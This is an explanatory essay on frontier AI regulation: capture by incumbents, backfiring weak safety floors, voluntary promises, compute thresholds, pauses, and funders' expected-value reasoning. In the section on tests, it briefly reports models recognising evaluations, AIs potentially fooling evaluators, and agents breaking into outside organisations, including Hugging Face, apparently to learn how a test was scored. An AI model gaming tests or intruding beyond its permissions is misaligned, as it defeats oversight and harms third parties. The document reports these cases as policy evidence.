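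*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but its case doesn't depend on technology giants asking for one. It notes that these companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. It sees a greater risk from groups whose members AI could replace, such as lawyers, media companies and the health industry, because they could press the regulator for protection from AI.

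Smaller AI companies also seek favourable rules. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned the French start-up Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

### Who backed the state bills

If safety bills were a plan by large AI companies to keep out competitors, we would expect those companies to have supported them. We can test this by looking at the companies' positions on the four main state bills.

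| Bill | Outcome | Companies with the main duties | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Opposed | "Good on balance" after changes |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Wanted federal or European commitments to count instead | Supported |
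| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025, revised in 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Preferred federal rules | Supported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Supported | Supported |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models take steps to prevent catastrophes such as cyberattacks or biological attacks. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill. Transformer reported that every major AI company either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though members don't always share a group's position. About 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at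 top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

Start-up investors opposed the bill alongside the large companies. A letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, quoted by Local News Matters, claimed that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Supporters replied that very few start-ups spend $100 million on a model. Opponents still thought the bill would have a chilling effect on small businesses. This could happen if, for example, Meta stopped releasing models that start-ups build on, but the start-ups' dependence on Meta would then be part of the problem.

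NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which other trade groups and think tanks signed, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

This opposition is strong evidence against the simple form of the accusation. Altman had asked Congress to introduce licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed a much milder state bill a year later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then helped to fund Leading the Future. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the group's backers hold that regulation entrenches incumbents. OpenAI is one of the industry's two or three biggest incumbents, so if Brockman believed this, he would have had a commercial reason not to fund the group.

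Anthropic's behaviour over SB 1047 supports a subtler accusation. It asked Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, to allow enforcement only after harm had occurred. The Nation (2024) cites a Vox report that this disappointed safety groups, which had expected the company to welcome oversight. Wiener accepted most of Anthropic's proposals, and the company then gave the bill lukewarm support. The request lowered compliance costs for every developer the bill covered, so it didn't give Anthropic an advantage over the others.

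Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. It mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators satisfied opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The higher threshold would cut the jump in the invented example from a fifth of profit to 4%. This change helped growing companies, while removing the audits helped the largest ones, since only they would still have been audited.

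One expert in Wei and colleagues' study had suggested that a large company might welcome a law like SB 53 because it could turn the company's existing practices into legal duties, which would cost the company little and force competitors to do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 became law. Still, if the practices are good, the public gains when other companies have to follow them. The law is a case of capture only if it also prevents stronger rules.

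Illinois fits the critics' argument less well. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 requires an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, while Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, reported that the trade group TechNet opposed it. Its *Illinois Senate Passes SB 315* says that legislators negotiated amendments directly with Anthropic. So Anthropic had influence, and the law still became stricter than California's. Anthropic may have wanted audits, or it may have already made them harmless.

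### Whom the thresholds cover

Akerman, a law firm, estimates that Illinois's SB 315 reaches perhaps a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and describes everyone else as exempt. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives a slightly different account, in which any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations has some duties and those with revenue over $500 million have more. The California and New York laws use the same two figures, though New York's also requires the computing to have cost more than $100 million.

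These thresholds make the fixed-cost argument weak for the laws in force. A company with revenue of $10 million would have no duties unless it trained one of the world's largest models, and even then it would be exempt from the heaviest ones. More models will exceed the computing threshold as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. The revenue threshold should still exempt most newcomers from audits, unless legislators lower it.

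The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft from 2026, adds a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This would spare start-ups from the lighter duties too. But a revenue threshold can also exempt a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has no product to sell, even if its model is as dangerous as OpenAI's.

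### From publishing plans to needing permission

In 2026 the largest companies began to propose rules that went beyond requiring them to publish information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two plans that appeared eight days apart. OpenAI proposed evaluators who could not block a model's release, while Anthropic proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

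Anthropic had once opposed something similar. In 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that licensing "looks like picking winners". By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading AI companies, and a sceptic would say its view of licensing changed with its market position. Its view of the danger may also have changed, since AI agents had become much more capable by then. Market position alone may not explain the change, because OpenAI was in the same position and still didn't want evaluators to have a veto.

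In October Politico published a draft federal bill, weaker than Anthropic's public plan, that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only if it foresaw an imminent disaster, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. Officials would first have to persuade a federal judge. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override state rules on audits, public risk disclosures and incident reports.

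Safety advocates attacked the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it could make a dangerous model even harder to stop and that Anthropic's business interests had won. The critics he linked to included Alex Bores, whom the Anthropic-funded Public First network had backed for Congress. If Anthropic controlled the safety movement, these advocates, and Bores especially, would have been unlikely to attack the bill.

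Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft took its damage threshold from existing California law and was only a basis for discussion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the company was putting its business first by making it so hard to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of it. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts had feared that a company would use its reputation and access to obtain a weak law, and the episode fits that fear much better than it fits the theory of a company using regulation to keep out start-ups.

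On 30 November Amodei published stricter principles, according to Hot Air. Under them, developers would assess a model's risks before training it, and the government could block internal use as well as release. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, a costly step for a company that had just gone public at a value of about $1.5 trillion.

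A power to block training is closer to a licence than anything in the state laws, so it would limit competition more. Legislators could reduce the harm by setting deadlines for the regulator's decisions, having the government choose the evaluators, and charging developers in proportion to their revenue. Small developers could then afford the tests but would still have to wait for the results.

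## Weak or badly aimed rules that reduce safety

A rule that shelters large companies may still make AI safer, but other rules could make AI less safe than having no rule, even if nobody campaigned against them. This can happen when one company does less on safety because the law makes another do more, or when officials stop worrying because a rule exists.

### A model of two companies

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyse a game between two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for one market, for example by turning it into software that summarises doctors' notes. In the full version, both companies choose how much to invest in performance and in safety. A simpler version with only safety also shows the effect, and it has four steps.

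1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer raises the product's safety from zero to *β₀*, which costs it *c₀β₀²*, or quits.
3. The specialist raises safety from *β₀* to a final level, *β₁*, which costs it *c₁*(*β₁* − *β₀*)², or quits.
4. The product earns *rβ₁*. The developer receives a share, *δ*, and the specialist receives the rest. If either has quit, both get nothing.

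Each company wants the largest payoff for itself:

- Developer: *δrβ₁* − *c₀β₀²*
- Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ₁* − *c₁*(*β₁* − *β₀*)²

Revenue rises with safety because customers will pay for a safer product. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last, so both companies stop adding safety at some point. The developer moves first and can predict what the specialist will do.

Laufer and colleagues say a game exhibits backfiring if some safety floor above zero leads to a lower final level of safety than no floor. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that whenever both companies in this simple game get some of the revenue, some floor will backfire if the regulator applies it to the specialist alone. That floor is always weak, meaning below the level of safety the companies would have reached without a rule.

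### The effect in numbers

Let *c₀*, *c₁* and *r* all equal 1, and let the companies split revenue equally. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety however much the developer has invested, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer invests 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to do all the work, and its payoff falls to 0.0049. That is still better than quitting, so it complies. The developer gets 0.245 without investing anything, and final safety is 0.49.

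Without the floor, the developer would have been worse off doing this, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer's revenue would have halved. The floor forces the specialist to fill the gap, so the developer gives up only 0.005 in revenue to save 0.0625 in costs. The theorem's proof relies on the same comparison, since a floor just below the unregulated level costs the developer almost no revenue while the saving stays large.

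The formulas of Laufer and colleagues give these results for other floors:

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
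| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, a floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by about a quarter in the worst case. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before, so the floor changes nothing. Above 0.5, the floor raises safety even though it covers only the specialist, unless it is so high that one of the companies would lose money and quit.

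The paper's worked example uses the same floor of 0.49 but lets the companies renegotiate their shares once they know about it. They choose the split with the largest combined payoff, which gives the developer 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%. The developer then invests 0.245 and the specialist adds another 0.245. Safety again falls to 0.49, but the developer has barely reduced its effort. It gains by taking most of the revenue, and the specialist makes no profit. In the equal-split example, the developer stops investing in safety altogether, but that result depends on the split staying fixed. In Laufer and colleagues' simulations of the full game, some floors backfired under all three bargaining rules they tried.

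### Why rules on both companies can help

Compared with the first row of the table, the last row doubles safety and raises each company's payoff by a third. The companies would not reach this result by themselves. If the developer voluntarily invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding 0.5, and the developer would end up with 0.125, less than it earns in the first row. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the larger investment. Floors on both companies solve the problem because each knows that the other must invest its share. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest that it may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

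Covering both companies doesn't help if the floors are weak. With a floor of 0.1 on the developer and 0.49 on the specialist, the developer would invest 0.1 and safety would still fall to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues found that a rule can backfire when it covers both companies, but never when it covers only the developer.

### What the model leaves out

The game mostly has one developer and one specialist, so a specialist can't switch to a safer model and developers don't compete for customers. Laufer and colleagues leave competition and the size of the effect to later research. They also treat safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. But a medical software company can't stop thieves from stealing the underlying model or detect most of the flaws it inherited. If specialists can't replace a developer's safety work, a weak rule on specialists could do more harm than calculated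 above.

The other important assumption is that customers pay for safety. A hospital will pay for software that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. If companies had no market incentive to invest in a kind of safety, they would invest nothing without a rule, so a minimum standard could not reduce their investment. Minimum standards are therefore more likely to backfire for everyday product safety than for catastrophic risk.

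In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers, who may then check less carefully themselves. He also says that the model doesn't measure any existing law. California, New York and Illinois put their frontier safety duties on developers, where the model predicts no backfire, and the EU's AI Act puts duties on both developers and the companies that build on their models. The finding counts more against the trade groups' proposal that California regulate the misuse of models instead of their development, because a weak law of that kind would come closest to the case in which the model predicts that safety falls.

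### Promises in place of laws

A company's promise can have a similar effect on legislators. If AI companies say they already test their models and will stop when the danger is too great, a legislator with time for one technology bill may choose another subject. The companies can later withdraw the promise, leaving no law in its place. Habryka makes this kind of complaint about responsible scaling policies.

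A company can easily withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone does lose ground to its rivals, but companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the policy now gives the least protection when it matters most. Anthropic may still choose to wait, as it did when it delayed training a new model that autumn, but the decision now rests entirely with the company.

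Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, expects companies to drop their safety policies whenever they become inconvenient. He considers the existing policies far too weak to prevent extinction, and he would like an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He also warns that if the law makes companies follow whatever policy they publish, they may publish one that commits them to nothing.

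The White House accord of September 2026, the most prominent set of promises so far, is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would then repeat the check and report to a board committee. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

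It is hard to find a law that voluntary safety commitments have prevented. The Biden administration obtained commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and three months later it ordered developers to report their safety tests. California's SB 53 required companies to publish safety plans, as they had already been doing voluntarily. In both cases the commitments came first and gave officials something to build on. Federal legislation on frontier AI has stalled, but divided government would probably have stalled it even without the 2023 commitments.

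The accord could do more harm as a model for a weak federal law. ABP Live notes that its text leaves open making some of its provisions binding. If Congress copied them into a bill that also overrode state laws, companies might face a looser audit in place of Illinois's annual one. Safety advocates who welcomed the accord would then struggle to explain why its terms were no longer good enough.

### Tests that reassure too much

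Most proposals for regulating advanced AI depend on tests, but a model that passes a test may still be dangerous. A poor test usually finds more problems than no test, but it can reduce safety if people drop another precaution because the model passed.

Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and companies release models gradually, which prevents harm from half of the dangerous ones. Then 5% of models cause harm. A law now requires a test, and companies start releasing every model that passes to everyone at once. If the test catches 70% of the dangerous models, only 3% of models cause harm, so the law has helped. If it catches 40%, 6% of models cause harm, so the law has made things worse. If the companies had also kept the gradual release, only 3% would cause harm even with the weaker test.

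Safety tests may miss a lot. Dickens points out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that companies can aim for a better score without making the model safer. He thinks the tests are least reliable for the worst dangers, because an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool its evaluators. In a milder case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

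Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that audits and paperwork create a false sense of control, and that the companies best at compliance may also be the best at managing appearances. Companies may also divide or relabel a product to keep it out of a regulated category, or push the risk onto their customers. Paz reasons from complex systems theory, so the paper offers problems to watch for more than evidence that they have happened.

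Whoever pays for an audit can affect its result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top-rated securities later failed. Under the accord, AI companies would likewise hire their own auditors.

Tests of dangerous abilities can also go wrong, as they did when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations. A law that requires more of these tests, but does not require companies to run them securely, could cause more such incidents.

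Dickens still counts tests among the better requirements that don't impose heavy burdens. Tests give officials information, and a later law could order a company to shut down any model with certain results. Publishing results and protecting whistleblowers also make the public more likely to hear about frightening behaviour before a disaster. These benefits are largest if officials treat a pass as limited evidence and keep other precautions. Illinois's audit requirement dates only from 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether officials will do so.

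### Measures that go out of date

Many legislators have chosen which AI models a law covers by the amount of computing used to train them. This amount is easy to measure, and a company can estimate it before training starts. But legislators care about what a model can do, and the amount of computing is only a proxy for that.

The amount of computing used to train a model becomes a worse guide to its danger over time. If better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of ability every year, then after three years a company could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.25 × 10^25. The law's fixed threshold would no longer cover the new model, though it would be just as dangerous as the old one. Distillation from a stronger model can also reduce the computing needed. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including ordinary ones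 that pose little danger by then.

Numbers like this can also spread by imitation. President Biden's 2023 order is no longer in force, but its figure of 10^26 operations now appears in the California, New York and Illinois laws and in the FRONTIER Act. Legislators may have had good reasons to agree on one number, since companies prefer uniform rules, but the first choice still influenced the later ones.

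Lock-in affects a law's purpose as well as its numbers. In Samin's jailbreak scenario, from *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, advocates who later wanted to extend the law to cover extinction risk would need officials who were still willing to listen and enough votes to pass an amendment. Some of the people voting might have supported the first law because they expected to enjoy AI's economic benefits once developers had fixed the jailbreaks. Advocates would now be asking them to wait longer for an unrelated reason, and AI companies would oppose the change.

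Several people who replied to Samin thought that imperfect rules were still a better start. One of them supposed an 80% chance that AI will advance slowly enough for governments to react and a 20% chance that it won't. A strategy with a 50% chance of success in the slow case and none in the fast case would then work 40% of the time, while one with a 5% chance in both cases would work 5% of the time. Samin replied that if smarter-than-human AI arrives soon, the extra months gained from weak rules won't matter. So the value of an imperfect first law depends on whether there will be time to improve it.

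Dickens looked for evidence that weak laws lead to stronger ones and found it inconclusive. Weak laws might make politicians more comfortable with regulation, or they might cause what he calls regulation fatigue, in which people ask why they need more rules when they already have some. The most rigorous study he found was a 1983 review of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request more readily agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and sometimes agreeing to the small request made people less likely to agree to the large one. Research on how individuals answer requests is also a poor guide to legislatures, whose members change and are lobbied by professionals.

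State AI laws are better evidence, and so far they have not been hard to change. New York soon revised the RAISE Act, Colorado replaced its 2024 law, and Illinois required the kind of audits that California had dropped. This record counts against both lock-in and regulation fatigue, though Colorado's change shows that an amended law can also be weaker. Legislators can make outdated thresholds less of a problem by letting an agency adjust them. The EU's AI Act, which presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, lets the European Commission change the figure without a new law. But a hostile official could also raise the threshold until it covers no models.

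Dickens concludes that weak regulations are worth supporting but campaigners should spend most of their effort on strong ones. He notes that endorsing a modest bill has little downside, since a statement of support for SB 53 didn't take votes from a better bill. The main risk he sees is that an endorsement could confuse people who know the group for demanding a global halt.

### Whether a pause could backfire

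A strong rule can also reduce safety if it is badly aimed. The main example is a pause, a period in which companies may not train more powerful models. Campaigners want a pause so that safety research can catch up. Opponents predict that less careful developers would take the lead during the pause, and that AI abilities would jump suddenly when it ended.

One argument is that a temporary ban on training could lead to a jump to much larger models when it ends. During the ban, manufacturers would keep making better chips, companies could keep building data centres, and researchers would find more efficient methods. People in the field call the unused capacity a computing overhang. Suppose the largest training run today uses one unit of computing and the amount available for a run grows fourfold each year. Without a pause, companies would train a model with four units next year and one with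 16 the year after, so they would have a year to find problems in the smaller model before building the larger one. After a two-year pause, they could go straight from one unit to 16.

In this example, the pause doesn't bring the 16-unit model any earlier, but when that model arrives, nobody will have studied the one in between. Safety researchers often learn most from models close to the ones they are worried about. Better training methods developed during the pause would make the jump larger.

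Supporters of a pause reply that companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from better models, so a pause would also slow the growth in computing. If available computing only doubled each year, the jump would be fourfold instead of sixteenfold. Supporters add that governments could end the pause in stages, allowing four units first and 16 a year later, which would restore the missing step and still gain a year. This would probably work if governments kept to the schedule, but companies with thousands of idle chips would press for the limit to rise faster, and a government that had imposed the pause reluctantly might agree.

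They also disagree about what researchers could do with the time. Two extra years of work on existing models could produce better ways to test and control them. Samin doubted that a couple of years would be enough. He thinks a pause with a fixed end date mostly postpones the danger, so he wants a ban on building superintelligence that lasts until researchers know how to control it.

Whether a pause helps less careful developers depends on whom it covers. If one company stops voluntarily, its customers and some of its staff may move to competitors. A national law prevents this among the companies it covers, but foreign developers can continue. Samin guessed that politicians who tried to stop a technology had historically either failed or seen their countries lose. In autumn 2026, Chinese models were about six and a half months behind American ones, so a year-long American pause might seem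 enough to give China the lead.

It would probably take longer than that, because Chinese developers rely on American chips and on distillation from American models. Once they had caught up with the last American release, they would have no newer one to copy. The claim that Chinese developers would be less careful also needs evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both had serious security incidents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues more broadly that governments that drop safeguards for fear of a rival do not become more secure, and that AI's security risks call for stronger rules. This is a good answer to people who oppose all regulation on these grounds, but a weaker one to the worry about a pause, since a country could keep strict safety rules and still allow training.

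A treaty that covered China and the United States would avoid most of this problem, which is why PauseAI US asks for one. But it would need the Senate's approval and a way to check that neither country was training in secret. Without a treaty, advocates have to decide whether a national pause would be better than none, which depends largely on how long it would last. A pause of a few weeks or months would use up only part of the American lead and let little unused computing power build up. A pause of several years could cause both of the problems its opponents predict.

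## Estimating whether an effort helps or harms

A funder has to decide whether to support a campaign for a pause before knowing how long the pause would last or whom it would cover. The arithmetic is simple, but finding a defensible estimate of the chance that a policy will turn out badly is difficult.

### Why counting influence misses harm

Policy groups mostly report their influence, such as citations by officials, meetings held and laws passed. These are easy to count, but a group that gets a harmful clause into a law scores as well on these measures as one that adds a useful clause.

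Suppose a grant has a 20% chance of changing policy, and the donor values a good change at +100, a bad one at −100, and no change at 0. If the donor thinks that any change has a 60% chance of being good, the grant has a 12% chance of gaining 100 and an 8% chance of losing 100. Its expected value, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes, is +4. Someone who measured only influence would count every change as a success and score the grant at 20. If any change had a 45% chance of being good, the expected value would be −2, but the influence score would still be 20.

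More influence makes a grant with negative expected value worse. If a better-connected group had a 40% chance of changing policy, the influence score would double to 40, but the expected value, assuming a 45% chance that the change helps, would fall to −4.

The break-even point also depends on how large the harm would be compared with the benefit. If a harmful change would do twice as much harm as a good one would do good, the chance of a good change has to be above two in three for the grant to be worth making. Some of the feared harms of AI policy, such as a war or a permanent seizure of power, could be much larger than the benefits of an ordinary safety law.

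Muehlhauser used a similar example in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units, or one for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of destroying 100 units, its expected value falls to 20 units, or one for every $50,000. It is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but it may now be a worse use of the money than something else. The foundation practises "hits-based giving", which means backing long shots in the hope that a few succeed enormously. It can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but harmful grants offset the successes. Muehlhauser wrote that he had met this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other work, including technical research on AI alignment.

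His model of successful policy work was a 1991 report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, which two foundations paid for. Senator Sam Nunn said it had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues, and Congress soon funded a programme to help former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals. That is good evidence of influence, but the work counts as a success because the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. AI policy rarely produces such countable results, so evaluators are tempted to assess only the influence.

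### Paying to learn the sign first

If the donor could commission research that showed for certain whether the policy change would be good, they could drop the project if it wasn't and avoid the 8% chance of harm. This would raise the project's value from 4 to 12, so the research would be worth up to 8 before subtracting its cost. If the policy had only a 45% chance of being good, a sensible donor would make no grant without the research, but could expect a gain of 9 with it. The research is worth most when the odds are even. At the 51/49 odds that Karnofsky thought too optimistic, the grant alone would be worth only 0.4, but knowing for certain whether the policy would be good would raise that to 10.2.

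Real research is less conclusive. If it gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would raise the project's value at 60% odds from 4 to 8. If it were right only 60% of the time, it would add nothing, because a negative finding would lower the donor's odds only from 60% to 50%, which is not low enough to change the decision.

The record suggests that research on AI strategy has often been closer to the unreliable end. Open Philanthropy funded work on which "intermediate goals" were worth pursuing, meaning aims more specific than reducing existential risk but broader than a single project, such as tighter regulation. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that there was "very little consensus" on which of these goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether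 faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more experienced people now had views. He and others had tried to clarify these questions, but he was not sure they had made much difference.

Two years later, Muehlhauser was more confident about some policies. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), he favoured licences for developers of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and ten other measures, but warned that any of them could turn out to be net negative. He had also changed his mind about "US boosting", his name for policies such as subsidies for chip factories and public funding for AI research. He had been weakly in favour a year earlier, but further analysis moved him to weakly against, largely because such policies would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He said that more analysis could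 move him back. Research therefore changed at least one important funder's judgement of whether a policy would help or harm, but a donor who had funded a subsidy campaign on his earlier advice would have learned within a year that he now expected it to do harm.

Research also takes time, and the chance to influence policy may pass. If waiting for certainty halved the chance of changing policy, the project would be worth 6, still more than the 4 it is worth without research. If waiting cut the chance by more than two-thirds, the donor would do better to act on the 60% guess. That could easily happen in AI policy, since the members of Congress who sought out safety advocates after the Hugging Face attack may not stay interested for long.

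### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning groups will do harm more often than they should if each can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, prove this for people who all want the common good but judge an action's value separately. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, and that person is likely to be the one who has overestimated its value most. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

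Suppose that publishing a particular report would do harm, with a true value of −1. Five groups estimate the value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each group has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking that the report would do good. The chance that at least one of the five thinks so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With ten groups, it is about 82%.

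The five groups could agree on a rule for deciding together. The table gives the chance that the report comes out under each of three rules, when its true value is −1 and when it is +1.

| Rule | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can publish | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | About 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote is correct 97% of the time in both cases. Requiring everyone to agree almost eliminates harmful reports, but it also blocks a good report 58% of the time, because the most pessimistic group decides.

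This assumes that groups make their mistakes independently. If they read the same papers and trust the same few experts, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, a harmful report would come out 16% of the time under every rule. The curse would then be weaker, but a vote would not help. The AI safety field is probably somewhere in between, since many of its groups share funders and online forums.

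Coordination is most useful when one group can act without anyone's permission and nobody can undo the result. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the examples of leaking information about weapons technology and releasing rabbits in Australia. In AI policy, publishing details of how a model could help someone make a weapon fits this description, as does a stunt that ties the whole field to one party. Passing a law does not, because many people can already block a bill, which needs both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. If advocates also needed every allied group's approval before supporting a bill, they would move towards the table's bottom row. But one legislator can introduce a bill, and that may be enough to provoke the opposition.

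Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, the historical record does not clearly support it. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already unintentionally conform enough to offset the curse, in which case a further rule would make them too cautious. This seems plausible in a field where many people depend on the same foundations for their salaries.

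A foundation can also ask people in the field whether a project would help or harm. In 2023, before Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research to measure what language models could do, a staff member sent a survey to 47 senior people working on existential risk from AI. The worry was that better measurements would attract investment and speed up AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought the project would be positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. The majority was large enough to make a unilateralist's mistake unlikely, unless they all shared the same error. But the replies were not anonymous, and the staff member had a lot of influence over grants in the field, which may have made some people reluctant to object.

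### Cluelessness

All these calculations need a probability that a change will turn out well, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate one when the effects stretch far into the future. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, with no way of knowing that Adolf Hitler will be her distant descendant. Lenman argued that if the value of an act depends on all its consequences, people almost never know whether they are doing good.

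Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) that much of this ignorance is harmless. Helping someone across a road may delay a driver and change which children are born generations later, but not helping may also change who is born. A person who has no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to be better in one case than in the other can ignore them and decide by the foreseeable ones. Greaves called such cases simple cluelessness.

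She was more worried about what she called complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no good way to weigh them. Her main example is a donation that saves children's lives and may also change the size of future populations, which could be good or bad.

AI policy is full of considerations like this. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions that a takeover by a group of people might be worse than a takeover by AI, and that much safety work makes a human takeover relatively more likely. It also mentions that future AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case keeping them under control could seriously harm them. Either possibility could make work harmful on net even if it achieved its goal. In a reply to a reader, Schmied said that every item on his list had been known in principle for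 years, but that the list was unlikely to be complete.

Someone facing such considerations might refuse to name a single probability and say only that the chance of a good change is between 45% and 60%. The invented grant is then worth anything from −2 to +4. In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Andreas Mogensen examined a rule under which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better across the whole range. Under that rule, the donor may make the grant or refuse it. Mogensen argued that the rule also permits either choice between a malaria charity and one that grants the wishes of sick children, a conclusion few people would accept. DiGiovanni similarly thinks any verdict on AI safety work would be arbitrary.

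The donor has to decide anyway, and could use the middle of the range, 52.5%, as a best guess, which makes the grant worth +1. But the range was also a guess. If it had run from 40% to 55%, the middle would have been 47.5% and the grant would have been worth −1.

Another reply is that most effects fade, since governments repeal laws and competitors eventually do what a company would have done. For most policies this is a good reason to concentrate on the next few decades, but it doesn't apply to extinction or a permanent dictatorship, which would not fade. Many people work on AI policy to prevent those outcomes.

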